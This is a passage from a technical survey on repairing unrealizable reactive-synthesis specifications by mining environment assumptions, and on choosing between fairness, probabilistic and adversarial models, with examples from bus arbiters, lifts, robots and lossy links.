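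The first counterstrategy keeps r and c on forever. One candidate that rules it out is GF ¬r, but the specification stays unrealizable, and the solver returns a second counterstrategy:

| State | r | c | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | on | on | S1 |
| S1 | on | on | S2 |
| S2 | off | on | S3 |
| S3 | on | on | S1 |

The patterns for this graph give the following candidates, among others.

| Pattern | Formula that holds on every run | Candidate assumption |
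|---|---|---|
| FG(S1 ∨ S2 ∨ S3) | FG c | GF ¬c |
| F S2, using r and c | F(c ∧ ¬r) | G(¬c ∨ r) |
| F S2, using only c | F c | G ¬c |
| F(S2 ∧ X S3), using r and then c | F(¬r ∧ X c) | G(¬r → X ¬c) |

GF ¬c was enough in the earlier example, but here the environment can alternate c on and off, so c is never off twice in a row. G ¬c is sufficient but forbids clearing. Suppose the search adds G(¬c ∨ r) to GF ¬r. Then c must be off whenever r is off, but the environment can still turn both on at the next step, so the loop continues. Adding G(¬r → X ¬c) makes the specification realizable. Whenever r is off, c is off at that step and the next, so the system can keep g off at the first step and give a valid grant at the second.

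Alur and colleagues report this combination as one of their results, and G(¬r ∨ ¬c) ∧ G(r ∨ ¬c) as another. The second is equivalent to G ¬c, although each conjunct looks like a mild restriction on its own.

### The lift and the bus

In the first case study of Alur and colleagues, a lift serves three floors and may move up only if someone has pressed a button. The designer then adds a guarantee that the lift visits every floor infinitely often. The environment wins by never pressing a button. From this single counterstrategy the tool generated three candidates. One contradicted the existing assumptions, and the other two made the specification realizable:

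- GF(b1 ∨ b2 ∨ b3): at least one of the three buttons is on infinitely often.
- G((¬b1 ∧ ¬b2 ∧ ¬b3) → X(b1 ∨ b2 ∨ b3)): after any step with no button on, one is on at the next step.

A template would have needed three variables and given eight instances, only one of which the counterstrategy satisfies. Alur and colleagues prefer the first assumption, which is the weaker of the two. A building that empties for good would violate it, but the harm is small because a pressed button stays on until the lift arrives, so the assumption can fail only when no one is waiting. The designer could also drop the new guarantee, but a tool that can only add assumptions would not offer this option.

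The second case study uses the AMBA bus arbiter without the assumption GF HREADY, which stops a slave from blocking the bus forever. The tool recovered this formula after processing one counterstrategy with five states and generating five candidates. A search for all solutions with at most two added formulas processed five counterstrategies, the largest with 25 states. Another solution combined G(HREADY → X ¬HBUSREQ0) with G(¬HREADY → X ¬HBUSREQ0), so master 0 could never request the bus after the first step.

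### Interpolation

The designer still has to select signals for Alur and colleagues' tool. For the bus, a bad selection could produce the assumption GF ¬hburst1 or GF hlock0. Each rules out the first counterstrategy, but Cavezza and Alrajeh found that neither makes any additional set of guarantees realizable.

Their own method selects the signals automatically. It translates one run of the counterstrategy and an unrealizable core into two propositional formulas, α for the run and the assumptions and β for the guarantees. These contradict each other because the run violates the guarantees. A solver then computes an interpolant, a formula that follows from α, contradicts β and uses only variables that occur in both. The interpolant describes what the environment did to cause the violation, and its negation gives the candidate assumptions. Excluding one run is enough to rule out the counterstrategy,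 since a counterstrategy has to satisfy the assumptions against every system. The resulting assumptions are weaker than those that exclude all of its runs. If the interpolant doesn't have a suitable form, however, the method returns only "false".

For the lift, the method found the same two assumptions and a third, that some button is on at the start. This contradicts the existing assumption that no button is on at the start, so the specification becomes realizable only because no environment can satisfy the assumptions. For the bus, the method found 17 sufficient refinements with two masters, 8 with four and 80 with eight. One refinement for two masters, G(hready ∨ X hready), requires the bus to be ready at least every second step, although GF hready would have been enough.

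The remaining refinements for the bus require hmaster, the signal that identifies the current owner, to change infinitely often. Cavezza and Alrajeh regard them as related to the missing assumption, because ownership can change only when the bus is ready. But hmaster is an output, so an arbiter could violate such an assumption itself by never handing over the bus, and then it would not have to satisfy any liveness guarantee for the waiting masters.

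### Shorter and faster repairs

The loop adds formulas without removing any, so a later formula can make an earlier one redundant. In *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) record which counterstrategies each formula rules out, and delete a formula if the others rule out all the same counterstrategies. They also tested a hybrid search that keeps both the shortened and the original combinations. The table gives the number of distinct solutions found in 24 hours on three versions of the bus and three Lego robots, with the most common number of added formulas in brackets.

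| Specification | Original search | With deletion | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, 2 masters | 84 (4) | 59 (2) | 229 (2) |
| Bus, 4 masters | 48 (4) | 24 (3) | 93 (4) |
| Bus, 8 masters | 10 (4) | 0 | 3 (4) |
| ColorSort | 28 (5) | 22 (1) | 59 (6) |
| GyroAspect | 896 (3) | 483 (2) | 680 (2) |
| Humanoid | 150 (3) | 36 (1) | 164 (2) |

Deletion gives fewer solutions, but they are shorter and restrict the environment less. The solution counts include equivalent formulas that are written differently.

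Computing the counterstrategy explicitly is another bottleneck, since it often has thousands of states. In *A Symbolic Justice Violations Transition System for Unrealizable GR(1) Specifications*, Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert (2017) compute a compact symbolic version without listing the states. This was orders of magnitude faster than explicit computation on 14 unrealizable robot specifications and other benchmarks. Maoz, Ringert and Shalom (2019) used the symbolic version in a repair algorithm that can suggest many repairs but may find none for some repairable specifications. Their second algorithm works directly from the specification and finds a repair whenever one exists. It suggests only one, so a designer who rejects it as unrealistic has no alternative.

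### Searching for a similar specification

*Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) presents AuRUS, a tool that accepts any LTL formula and changes guarantees as well as assumptions. AuRUS uses a genetic algorithm that starts by adding simple assumptions, such as GF x for an input x, and then repeatedly alters formulas or combines parts of different specifications. It scores each result on three criteria: whether it is realizable, how many subformulas it shares with the original, and how many of the original's behaviours it preserves. It assesses the last by model counting, estimating how many runs up to a fixed length satisfy each formula.

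Their example is the arbiter with an input a that shows when the resource is accessible. The initial set of candidates already contains the repair GF a. Another repair changes the guarantee G(¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2)) in two places, to G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2). The new specification is realizable, but it lets the arbiter grant access while the resource is inaccessible, which the original guarantee was meant to prevent. Similarity to the original text is therefore weak evidence that a repair preserves what the designer wanted.

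A language model could also propose candidates for such a search, perhaps using signal names and documentation that the other methods ignore. The solver would still check only whether the specification becomes realizable.

### Why a sufficient assumption may still be false

The specification is the only information these loops use about the real environment. The solver can show that a mined assumption makes the specification realizable, but not that clients, slaves or passengers will obey it. For the GyroAspect robot, a search found 896 ways to make the specification realizable, and realizability gives no reason to prefer one over another.

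The bus experiments make the methods look more reliable than they are for a new design. The experimenters had removed a known assumption, so they could recognize the right answer, but a designer who is missing an assumption has no known answer to compare against. Brizzio and colleagues therefore say that a domain expert has to review every repair and decide whether it is reasonable to expect the environment to satisfy a new assumption.

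An expert can start by judging the behaviour that an assumption excludes, which is often easier than judging the formula. The assumption G(¬r → X ¬c) is wrong if a client could ever drop its request and send a clear one step later, no matter how well the synthesized controller performs in the game.

A mining method should also propose few candidates, because nobody will review hundreds of formulas carefully. *Mining Missing Assumptions from Counter-Examples* describes a method for a similar problem in hardware verification, where a design often fails a check only because the model allows unrealistic inputs. The method generates several counterexamples for the same property, mines assumptions from them, and filters these so that the user has only a few to review.

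### Signs of a bad mined assumption

Some bad assumptions can be recognized before anyone collects data:

- **The assumption contradicts an existing one.** The third lift assumption did this. A satisfiability check on all the assumptions together finds the problem.
- **The assumption forbids the hard case.** This can be hidden in a combination of formulas, as it was for c and for the requests of master 0. For each input event that the controller is supposed to handle, the designer can check whether the assumptions still allow it to happen infinitely often. If GF c is unsatisfiable together with the assumptions, the controller need not cope with repeated clearing.
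- **The system can make the assumption fail.** Any output in the formula is a reason to run the well-separation test from the section on vacuous guarantees. Maoz and Ringert, in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, evaluated 79 specifications and found that such failures were common.
- **The system can use the assumption to control the environment.** In the example with r and c, Cavezza and colleagues found that G(¬v → X ¬c) is sufficient by itself. The environment can always keep it by leaving c off, so the formula passes the well-separation test. But a controller can then prevent the client from clearing by keeping v off. This is realistic only if the client really waits for v before it clears.
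- **The assumption sets a deadline that the guarantees don't need.** The requirement that the bus be ready every second step is an example. A slower slave would break it, although the arbiter could have worked with that slave.

### Testing an assumption against data

A single violation in a recorded trace is enough to reject a safety assumption, unless the log is faulty. Suppose a log of four steps shows r as on, on, off, on, and c as off, on, off, on. The log is consistent with G(¬c ∨ r), because r is on whenever c is. It violates G(¬r → X ¬c), because r is off at the third step and c is on at the fourth.

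A log without violations is weaker evidence. If r was never false during the recording, G(¬r → X ¬c) holds on the log without having been tested, so the designer should count how often r was false. If n independent test runs contain no violation, the violation rate per run is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.1% for 3,000 runs. The bound applies only if the environment behaves in operation as it did in the tests, and a new controller may change that behaviour. Clients that never sent an early clear to the old arbiter may do so when the new one responds more slowly.

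No finite trace can refute a liveness assumption, because some continuation always satisfies it. The designer can, however, test a stronger assumption that sets a deadline. If HREADY was never off for more than 12 consecutive steps in the log, the log supports the assumption that it is on at least once in every 13 consecutive steps. This assumption implies GF HREADY, and a later trace can refute it. Such a trace would leave GF HREADY undecided, but it would show that the bus can be blocked for longer than expected.

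Simulation lets the designer run the new controller and create situations that are rare in logs. Counterstrategies from the refinement loop are useful test cases because they contain the behaviour that the assumptions exclude. However, a simulator only produces behaviour that someone has programmed, so if its clients never send a clear signal, every simulation will satisfy G ¬c.

A runtime monitor can keep testing the assumptions after deployment. For G(¬r → X ¬c), it only needs to store whether r was off at the previous step, and if so, it can report a violation as soon as c comes on. For GF HREADY, it needs a time limit, and an alarm means only that the wait has been unusually long. A monitor cannot undo actions the controller took under the assumption, so a designer who relies on a monitor also has to specify how the controller should respond to an alarm.

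## Choosing between a fairness assumption and a probability

Assumptions such as GF ¬cancel and GF HREADY rule out environments that block the system forever. A designer can express this expectation more generally with a fairness assumption or a probability. A fairness assumption requires the environment to make a certain move infinitely often if it can do so infinitely often. A probabilistic assumption gives the move a fixed positive probability each time it is possible. The two often lead to the same verdict and even the same controller. Their results can differ when the specification concerns the order of events, and only the probabilistic assumption limits how long the system is likely to wait.

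### Weak, strong and transition fairness

Suppose a scheduler decides which thread of a program runs next, and a thread is ready if it could run now. Weak fairness, written FG ready → GF run, requires the scheduler to run a thread infinitely often if the thread is always ready from some point on. For example, a thread that computes without ever waiting is always ready, so the scheduler must keep running it. The formula is equivalent to GF(¬ready ∨ run), which fits the GR(1) form.

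Strong fairness requires that a thread that is ready infinitely often also runs infinitely often, GF ready → GF run. For example, suppose a thread needs a lock that another thread keeps taking and releasing. The first thread is ready only while the lock is free, so a weakly fair scheduler may never run it, but a strongly fair scheduler must run it infinitely often.

Strong transition fairness has already been used to compute missing assumptions, and it applies the same rule to single marked moves in a game graph. For a marked move from s to t, the formula is GF s → GF(s ∧ X t). For example, a message on a lossy link may arrive or get lost. If the designer marks the move in which it arrives, a sender that retries forever gets infinitely many messages through. GR(1) could not directly express this assumption.

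The system can't force the environment to break strong transition fairness, because the environment can always take its marked moves in turn. The system could avoid a state s that has marked moves, but the assumption then holds and the system still has to meet its guarantees. *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* (Banerjee, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) points out that this protection covers only the marked moves. If the designer adds other assumptions, the system may still win by making one of those fail.

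Fairness can also concern the system's own turns, as in the register example from the first section, where the environment could keep acting and never let the system move. This kind of fairness depends on when the program is ready to move, which the specification cannot refer to because the program doesn't exist yet. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Fair Realizability and Synthesis*, Vardi adds a bit to each step of a run to record whether the program was ready, so that an automaton can check weak or strong fairness. Deciding realizability then becomes 2EXPTIME-complete even for a specification given as a Büchi automaton, a case that takes only exponential time without fairness.

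### Replacing fair moves with random ones

Chatterjee and colleagues solve games with marked moves by turning fairness into chance. Their reduction starts from a finite parity game and, with one correction explained below, works as follows:

1. Turn every environment state that has a marked move into a chance state.
2. Give each marked move from that state the same positive probability. If the state also has unmarked moves, add one more equally likely outcome, which leads to a copy of the state.
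3. In the copy, let the environment choose the next move itself.
4. Give the copy the same priority as the original state, and leave the rest of the game unchanged.

The chance state makes the marked moves keep happening, and the copy leaves the environment free to choose its moves in between. The correction to step 3 is that the copy must offer all the moves, not only the unmarked ones that Chatterjee and colleagues offer. Suppose a state has a marked move that leads back to it and an unmarked move that leads to the system's target. A fair environment can take the marked move forever, so the system loses. But if the copy offered only the unmarked move, the play would eventually reach the target.

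In the four-state cancel game, the only move that had to be marked was turning cancel off from state 10, where cancel is on and grant is off. In the random version, cancel goes off with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment chooses. If the environment always chooses to keep cancel on, the probability that cancel is still on after n steps is 2⁻ⁿ. The controller from the GR(1) example therefore grants infinitely often with probability 1.

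Cancel still stays on forever in one run, but that run has probability 0. The system therefore wins almost surely (with probability 1) but not surely (on every run). In the original game, that run violates the fairness assumption, so it doesn't count against the system.

In general, the system wins surely under fairness from exactly the states where it wins almost surely in the random game. One direction has a short proof. In the random game, a run that visits a chance state infinitely often takes each of that state's marked moves infinitely often with probability 1. The run is therefore fair with probability 1, so a strategy that wins on every fair run wins almost surely in the random game.

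For the other direction, take a strategy that wins the random game almost surely. Such a strategy needs no memory in a parity game, so we can assume its reply depends only on the current position. Suppose the environment beats this strategy on some fair run, and let C be the set of positions the run visits infinitely often. The lowest priority in C is odd because the system loses. Every marked move from a position in C leads to a position in C because the run is fair, and the system's replies also stay in C.

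In the random game, the environment can then follow the run into C with positive probability. The random moves cannot take the play out of C, and the environment can choose its own moves so that the play keeps visiting every position in C. The system would lose with positive probability, which contradicts the choice of strategy.

Banerjee and colleagues use the reverse reduction. They turn each chance state into an environment state, mark all its moves, and prove that the winning states stay the same for generalized Rabin conditions. Like parity conditions, these depend only on which states of the game the run visits infinitely often. In both reductions, the size of the probabilities doesn't matter as long as they are positive.

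However, the graph has to be finite. For example, a queue with no maximum length might start with one item and, at each step, gain an item with probability 0.6 or lose one with probability 0.4. It becomes empty with probability 2/3, but if the two probabilities are swapped, it becomes empty with probability 1. A fairness assumption can't distinguish these cases, because a queue that grows forever has each length only finitely often and so satisfies the assumption trivially.

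### Planning by trial and error

Planning researchers make the same distinction for an agent whose actions can have several outcomes. A strong solution reaches the goal whatever the outcomes are. A strong cyclic solution may retry actions and reaches the goal if the outcomes are fair. For example, a robot trying to remove a block from a table has no strong solution if every attempt could fail, but repeating the action is a strong cyclic solution.

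Retrying helps only if the goal is still reachable after each failure. If a failed attempt can push the block out of reach, the robot needs another action. The audit of robot supervisors in the section on vacuous guarantees checked this condition, and a supervisor that passes it reaches the goal under either a fairness assumption or a probabilistic model.

*Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) compares two versions of the assumption. Under state-action fairness, if the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, every possible outcome occurs infinitely often. This is strong transition fairness with all outcomes marked. Under stochastic fairness, each outcome has a positive probability, possibly unknown, and the goal must hold with probability 1. For a goal of the form "eventually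 reach the target", a finite-memory policy succeeds under one version if and only if it succeeds under the other.

### A goal on which fairness and chance disagree

The fairness assumption and the probability no longer agree when the goal describes a sequence of events. Aminof and colleagues give an example with three states in a row, l, m and r. Both l and r lead only to m, and m leads to either l or r. The run starts in l, and the agent has only one action, so there is only one policy. The goal F(l ∧ XX l) requires the run to be in l at some point and again two steps later.

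If both outcomes at m have probability 1/2, each visit to l leads back to l two steps later with probability 1/2. The probability that n visits in a row fail to do so is 2⁻ⁿ, and the run returns to l infinitely often with probability 1. The policy therefore achieves the goal almost surely.

Under state-action fairness it doesn't. The run l, m, r, m, l, m, r, m, … is fair because it moves from m to both l and r infinitely often, but two steps after every l it is in r. Fairness allows the environment to repeat this pattern forever, whereas under random choice that has probability zero. Similarly, a lossy link that loses every second packet is fair, but it never delivers a message made of two packets that must arrive one directly after the other.

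This doesn't contradict the reduction from fair to random moves, which covers winning conditions defined by priorities on the states. The states l, m and r don't record where the run has come from. To handle the goal, a solver builds a deterministic automaton for it and takes the automaton's product with the states. The product has at least two versions of m, one for runs that have just come from l and one for those that have just come from r.

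In the regular run, the environment always goes to r from "m after l" and always goes to l from "m after r". Requiring fairness in the product is a stronger assumption than the designer's, because the environment must then sometimes go to l from "m after l". The regular run breaks this requirement, so the solver ignores that run and reports that the policy works.

Aminof and colleagues found this mistake in three papers published between 2013 and 2019, one of them by De Giacomo and Rubin themselves. The algorithms in these papers never miss a solution, but they can accept a policy that fails on a fair run. The algorithms are correct for stochastic fairness, because adding the automaton doesn't change the probabilities.

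The corrected algorithm defines unfair runs over the original states before forming the product. The agent then wins if the run is unfair by that definition or satisfies the goal. The algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the size of the goal, and Aminof and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case.

Designers who mark moves in a synthesis game face the same problem, because the game already contains the automaton for the specification. A mark on a state that records "the previous packet arrived" assumes that the link will sometimes deliver two packets in a row. The designer should check whether the real link can be expected to do this. Adding a memory bit to a specification can strengthen existing marks in the same way.

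### A stronger kind of fairness

A stronger definition of fairness can exclude such regular patterns without using probabilities. It comes from Banach–Mazur games, in which two players build an infinite run by taking turns extending it by any finite number of steps. A set of runs is large if the second player can always make the finished run belong to it. In the example with l, m and r, the runs that achieve the goal form a large set, because the second player can steer to l on their first turn and then append m and l.

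*Simple strategies for Banach-Mazur games* (2013) recalls Varacca and Völzer's 2006 proof that, under this notion, a set of runs of a finite graph is large exactly when it has probability 1, provided a finite automaton can express the property. This extends to games, where the system wins against an adversary that is fair in this stronger sense exactly when it wins with probability 1 against an adversary that moves at random.

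This gives stochastic fairness a meaning that doesn't depend on any particular distribution. It also shows that stochastic fairness is a strong assumption, because every finite pattern that remains possible infinitely often must eventually occur. That may be reasonable for electrical noise, but not for another controller that runs on a fixed schedule.

### Solving games with marked moves

A general solver can treat each marked move as a separate strong fairness condition, but the amount of computation grows quickly with their number. Banerjee and colleagues avoid this with a new operator, APre(W, R). It contains every state in CPre(R), from which the system can force the play into R in one step. It also contains every environment state that has a marked move into R and whose other moves all stay in W. The environment may delay the marked move, but the play cannot leave W in the meantime.

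For a Büchi game with target q, the winning states are

νW. μR. (q ∧ CPre(W)) ∨ APre(W, R).

In the four-state cancel game, 01 and 11, where the system has just granted, are added to R first, followed by 00. State 10 isn't in CPre(R), because the environment can keep cancel on. But the marked move from 10 leads to 00, and the other move leads back to 10, which is in W. APre therefore adds 10, and the system wins from all four states. The formula nests two computations, the same number as for a Büchi game without assumptions, while GR(1) synthesis needed three for GF ¬cancel.

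The same replacement works for GR(1) games and Rabin games. Any LTL formula can be handled as a Rabin game by adding the formula's automaton to the game. A Rabin condition consists of k pairs of state sets, and for at least one pair, a run must visit the first set infinitely often and the second finitely often. For a Rabin game with n states, the algorithm takes O(nᵏ⁺² k!) symbolic steps, regardless of how many moves the designer marks.

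Banerjee and colleagues implemented the algorithm in a tool, Fairsyn. In one test, Fairsyn synthesized a resource manager for a network program with three threads and two queues, assuming a fair scheduler and fair progress within each thread. The program can deadlock if both queues are full when a transmission fails. Fairsyn found the expected strategy, which stops one thread from adding packets to the first queue while the second is full. The smallest version of the test had 5.3 million states and 5.1 million marked moves and took 7 seconds. The largest had 87 million states and 90 million marked moves and took 203 seconds, on a machine with 48 cores and 1.5 TB of memory.

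A version of Fairsyn that treated each mark as a separate fairness condition did not finish within two hours on any randomly generated benchmark with more than four marked moves.

The developers also compared Fairsyn with StochasticSynthesis, a solver for games with chance, on a control problem with random disturbances. The specification with one Rabin pair requires the state to stay in a certain region for at least two more steps whenever it enters.

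| Specification | States in the game | Fairsyn | StochasticSynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Rabin pair | 110,000 | 1.3 s | 9 min 18 s |
| One Rabin pair | 4.3 million | 35 s | out of memory |
| Two Rabin pairs | 110,000 | 1 min 23 s | 16 min 1 s |
| Two Rabin pairs | 4.3 million | 41 min 7 s | out of memory |

A designer who models the disturbances as random can therefore still use a solver built for fairness, as long as they only need to know whether the system wins with probability 1.

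Later work also applies fairness to the system. In *Fair ω-Regular Games* (2024), both players have marked moves, and a player who plays unfairly against a fair opponent loses. This rule suits two robots sharing a narrow passage, where neither should be able to win by blocking the other forever.

### How long the system may have to wait

Suppose an attempt to send a message succeeds with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of earlier attempts. The first success takes 100 steps on average. The probability that every attempt has failed is about 5% after 300 steps (0.99³⁰⁰) and falls below 0.1% after 688 steps.

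Fairness does not bound the wait for the first success, because for any number of steps, some fair run takes longer. The waits between successes can also grow, for example from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and so on, which makes the long-run average wait infinite. If each attempt uses one unit of energy and the robot's battery holds 1,000 units, the battery can run out before any attempt succeeds, even in a fair environment. *Fair Quantitative Games* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studies games that combine fairness with such energy requirements or with long-run average payoffs.

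A claim that holds "with probability 1" doesn't bound the wait either, unless the probability of success at each step is known. The system wins almost surely whether that probability is 0.01 or one in a million, but the average wait is 100 steps in the first case and a million in the second.

These figures are reliable only if steps succeed or fail independently. Suppose that half of all links succeed with probability 0.02 per step and the other half are permanently broken. The average success rate at the first step is still 0.01, but the probability that a link fails at all 300 steps is about 50% instead of 5%.

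A positive probability of success on each attempt also does not guarantee that some attempt succeeds with probability 1. If a link wears out so that successive attempts succeed with probability 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the probability that no attempt succeeds is about 58%. The reduction avoids this case because a chance state has the same probabilities at every visit.

### Which assumption to use

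If the environment's moves come from another program, a scheduler or a person, they may follow a pattern, and fairness is the safer assumption. A policy with finite memory that works under state-action fairness also achieves its goal with probability 1 under stochastic fairness, but the converse does not always hold. If the moves come from noise, with roughly stable and independent outcomes, a probabilistic assumption is reasonable and makes more specifications realizable.

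How much this choice matters depends on the form of the goal. For plain reachability, a fairness assumption and a probabilistic one give the same verdict, so the designer can use whichever solver is faster. For a goal about a sequence of events, the designer has to state whether fairness applies to the states of the environment or of the product, and check which one the tool uses.

A fairness assumption is not enough if the system has a deadline, a budget or a battery. The designer needs either numerical probabilities or a hard limit, such as an assumption that at least one of every ten consecutive packets arrives. A hard limit gives a guarantee on every run that respects it, but a single outage longer than the limit allows violates it. With probabilities, the designer can state how likely the system is to miss its deadline.

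The choice also depends on the available evidence. A finite log cannot refute fairness or any other liveness assumption, but it can be strong evidence against an assumed probability. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of at least 0.01, the chance of 1,000 attempts all failing would be less than 1 in 20,000. A designer with no data can still defend fairness by arguing from how the environment works, for example that other robots have distant goals and will eventually leave the passage.

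Neither a fairness assumption nor a probability suits an environment that tries to make the system fail, because it could delay the move that fairness requires for as long as the delay does damage. If some moves come from such an opponent and the rest from noise, the designer needs a game with both adversarial and random moves.

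## Combining random and adversarial uncertainty in one model

Most systems face several kinds of uncertainty at once. A radio link loses packets through noise, a hostile user may jam it, and its designer may know the loss rate only roughly. Treating all of this as adversarial makes many specifications unrealizable, while treating it all as random requires probabilities that may never have been measured. A single model can contain both random and adversarial moves, but the designer first has to decide how to treat each source.

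### Sorting the sources

A source of uncertainty is adversarial if it might react to what the system does, or if nobody can justify any limit on its probabilities. Jammers and controllers built by other teams usually belong in this category. A source is random if its outcomes have stable frequencies that the designer has measured well, as with electrical noise in a receiver. Sources whose frequencies the designer knows only within a range fall in between.

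*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, the inherent variability of a random event, from epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. For example, if 100 of 1,000 packets are lost and the losses are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the loss rate is about 0.08 to 0.12. With 1,000 losses in 10,000 packets, the interval shrinks to about 0.094 to 0.106. Whether the next packet will arrive remains uncertain even if the loss rate is known exactly.

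Each combination of sources leads to a different model.

| Uncertainty | Model | How a step works |
|---|---|---|
| Chance with known probabilities | Markov decision process (MDP) | The system chooses an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state |
| Chance and an adversary | Stochastic game | Depending on the state, the system, the adversary or chance makes the move |
| Chance with probabilities known only within limits | Robust MDP | The system chooses an action, an adversary picks the probabilities from an allowed set, and chance then determines the next state |

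Badings (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, argues that MDPs, even when extended with adversaries, capture aleatoric uncertainty well enough but do not handle epistemic uncertainty robustly. A stochastic game still needs an exact probability for every chance move.

In a stochastic game, the system looks for a strategy that maximizes its probability of satisfying the specification against a worst-case adversary. Doyen and Guha (2026) recall in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* that both players have optimal memoryless strategies if the specification is a parity condition. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for deciding the winner, even in parity games without chance.

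### One message under three models

Suppose a sender may transmit a message up to three times and learns after each attempt whether it arrived. Let Vₖ be the probability of delivery that the sender can guarantee with k attempts left, so V₀ = 0. If an attempt fails with probability p, then

Vₖ = (1 − p) + p · Vₖ₋₁.

In an MDP where each attempt fails independently with probability 0.1, the values are V₁ = 0.9, V₂ = 0.99 and V₃ = 0.999.

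In a robust MDP, an adversary could pick p from the range 0.1 to 0.3 before each attempt. It picks 0.3 every time, because a failed attempt always leaves the sender worse off than a successful one. The values are then 0.7, 0.91 and 0.973.

In a stochastic game where the adversary may drop any packet, p is effectively 1 and all three values are 0. The value would be 0 whether the sender tried a hundred times or never, so it doesn't help the designer choose between senders. A solver that maximizes the guaranteed probability could therefore return a sender that never tries, which would violate the "Never Give Up" goal of Bloem and colleagues.

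Limiting the adversary makes the game informative again. If the adversary can jam only one of the three attempts, and noise destroys each of the others with probability 0.1, the message arrives with probability 0.99. If it can jam two, the probability is 0.9. The state of the game has to record how many times the adversary can still jam. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) includes a robust model with a limited adversary under the name "lightning does not strike twice".

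The main risk of an MDP is that its probabilities are wrong. If the real loss rate is 0.3, delivery fails with probability 0.027 instead of 0.001, 27 times as often as the model predicts. Wrong probabilities can also lead to the wrong choice of strategy. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) states that optimal policies are usually very sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities.

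### When losses come together

The figures 0.999 and 0.973 come from multiplying the failure probabilities of the attempts, which is wrong if the losses share a cause. Suppose the link is down 10% of the time, each outage lasts through all three attempts, and no packets are lost otherwise. The loss rate is still 0.1, but the message arrives with probability 0.9, so failure is a hundred times as likely as in the independent case. If the link is down 30% of the time, the probability of arrival falls to 0.7.

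Letting an adversary vary the loss rate does not solve this problem. The figure of 0.973 requires each attempt to fail with probability at most 0.3, whatever happened before, but during an outage the next attempt fails with probability 1. Milder correlation can also bring the probability of delivery below this supposed worst case. If the first attempt fails with probability 0.1, but every attempt after a loss fails with probability 0.8, the message arrives with probability 0.936.

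A designer should therefore measure both the overall loss rate and how often an attempt fails directly after a loss. If the two rates differ, the model needs separate states for "no loss yet" and "last attempt lost", each with its own range. If the loss probability is 0.1 to 0.3 for the first attempt and 0.6 to 0.8 after a loss, the guaranteed probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3 · 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.808.

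### Letting an adversary pick from a set of probabilities

The most common robust model is the interval MDP, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains how to find the worst-case probabilities for one action. The algorithm first gives every next state its lower bound. It then raises each state's probability toward its upper bound, starting with the state that has the lowest value for the system, until the probabilities sum to one.

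For example, an attempt to send the message might have three outcomes. It succeeds with probability 0.7 to 0.9, the packet is lost with probability 0.1 to 0.3, or the transmitter breaks permanently with probability 0.01 to 0.05. The lower bounds add up to 0.81, which leaves 0.19 to distribute. The algorithm first raises the probability of a broken transmitter to 0.05, then uses the remaining 0.15 to raise the probability of a lost packet to 0.25, so the probability of success stays at 0.7. Repeating this for each attempt gives V₁ = 0.7, V₂ = 0.875 and V₃ ≈ 0.919.

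This calculation fits into value iteration, a standard method for MDPs that updates each state's value from those of its successors. Suilen and colleagues also describe a translation into a stochastic game, which adds, for each action, a state where the adversary picks the probabilities. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that this game needs exponential space even when the sets have linear bounds, and can be infinite for other sets.

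A lower bound of zero on a transition's probability can change what a system can guarantee. Suilen and colleagues require a positive lower bound for every transition that can occur, while *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) also allows zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 to 0.9, a sender that may retry forever eventually succeeds with probability 1. If the range is 0 to 0.9, the adversary can pick 0 every time, so the guaranteed probability of success is 0. A designer who enters zero only because the data are sparse therefore lets the adversary block a transition that is really random.

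The interval model also assumes that the adversary can pick the probabilities for each state and action independently of all the others, a property called (s,a)-rectangularity. Suilen and colleagues report that in models with this property, the best guaranteed reward is the same whether the adversary fixes the probabilities once or picks them again at each visit, provided both sides use strategies without memory. In the message example, the adversary gains nothing by changing the rate, because 0.3 is always its best choice.

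Rectangularity can make the adversary unrealistically strong. Suppose the sender has two channels and interference moves between them, so that each loses 0.1 to 0.3 of its packets but the two rates always add up to 0.4. A rectangular model omits this constraint, so the adversary can set both rates to 0.3, and the message arrives with probability 0.973, as before. When the rates must add up to 0.4, the sender can pick a channel at random before each attempt. If the adversary cannot see the choice in advance, each attempt fails with probability 0.2, and the message arrives with probability 0.992.

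Modelling connections between the adversary's choices in different states can make computation harder. For convex uncertainty sets and discounted rewards, evaluating a given policy takes polynomial time if these choices are independent, but is NP-hard in general. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) describes how this independence, called rectangularity, makes robust MDPs tractable but also conservative. A designer who gets a disappointing value should check whether the worst case combines probabilities that could never occur together.

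### A hard bound and a good average

A designer may have enough data to predict average performance but not enough to justify a safety limit. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) mentions the frequency of requests to a server and the average traffic in a town. Beyond-worst-case synthesis uses such data only when assessing average performance and treats the environment as an adversary when checking the safety limit.

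Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013) defined the problem in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*. The input is a game, a probabilistic model of the likely environment and two thresholds. The task is to find a finite-memory strategy that exceeds the first threshold on every run against every environment and exceeds the second on average against the likely environment. The strategy must therefore exceed the first threshold even when the environment makes moves to which the model gives probability zero, such as jamming that never occurred in the data.

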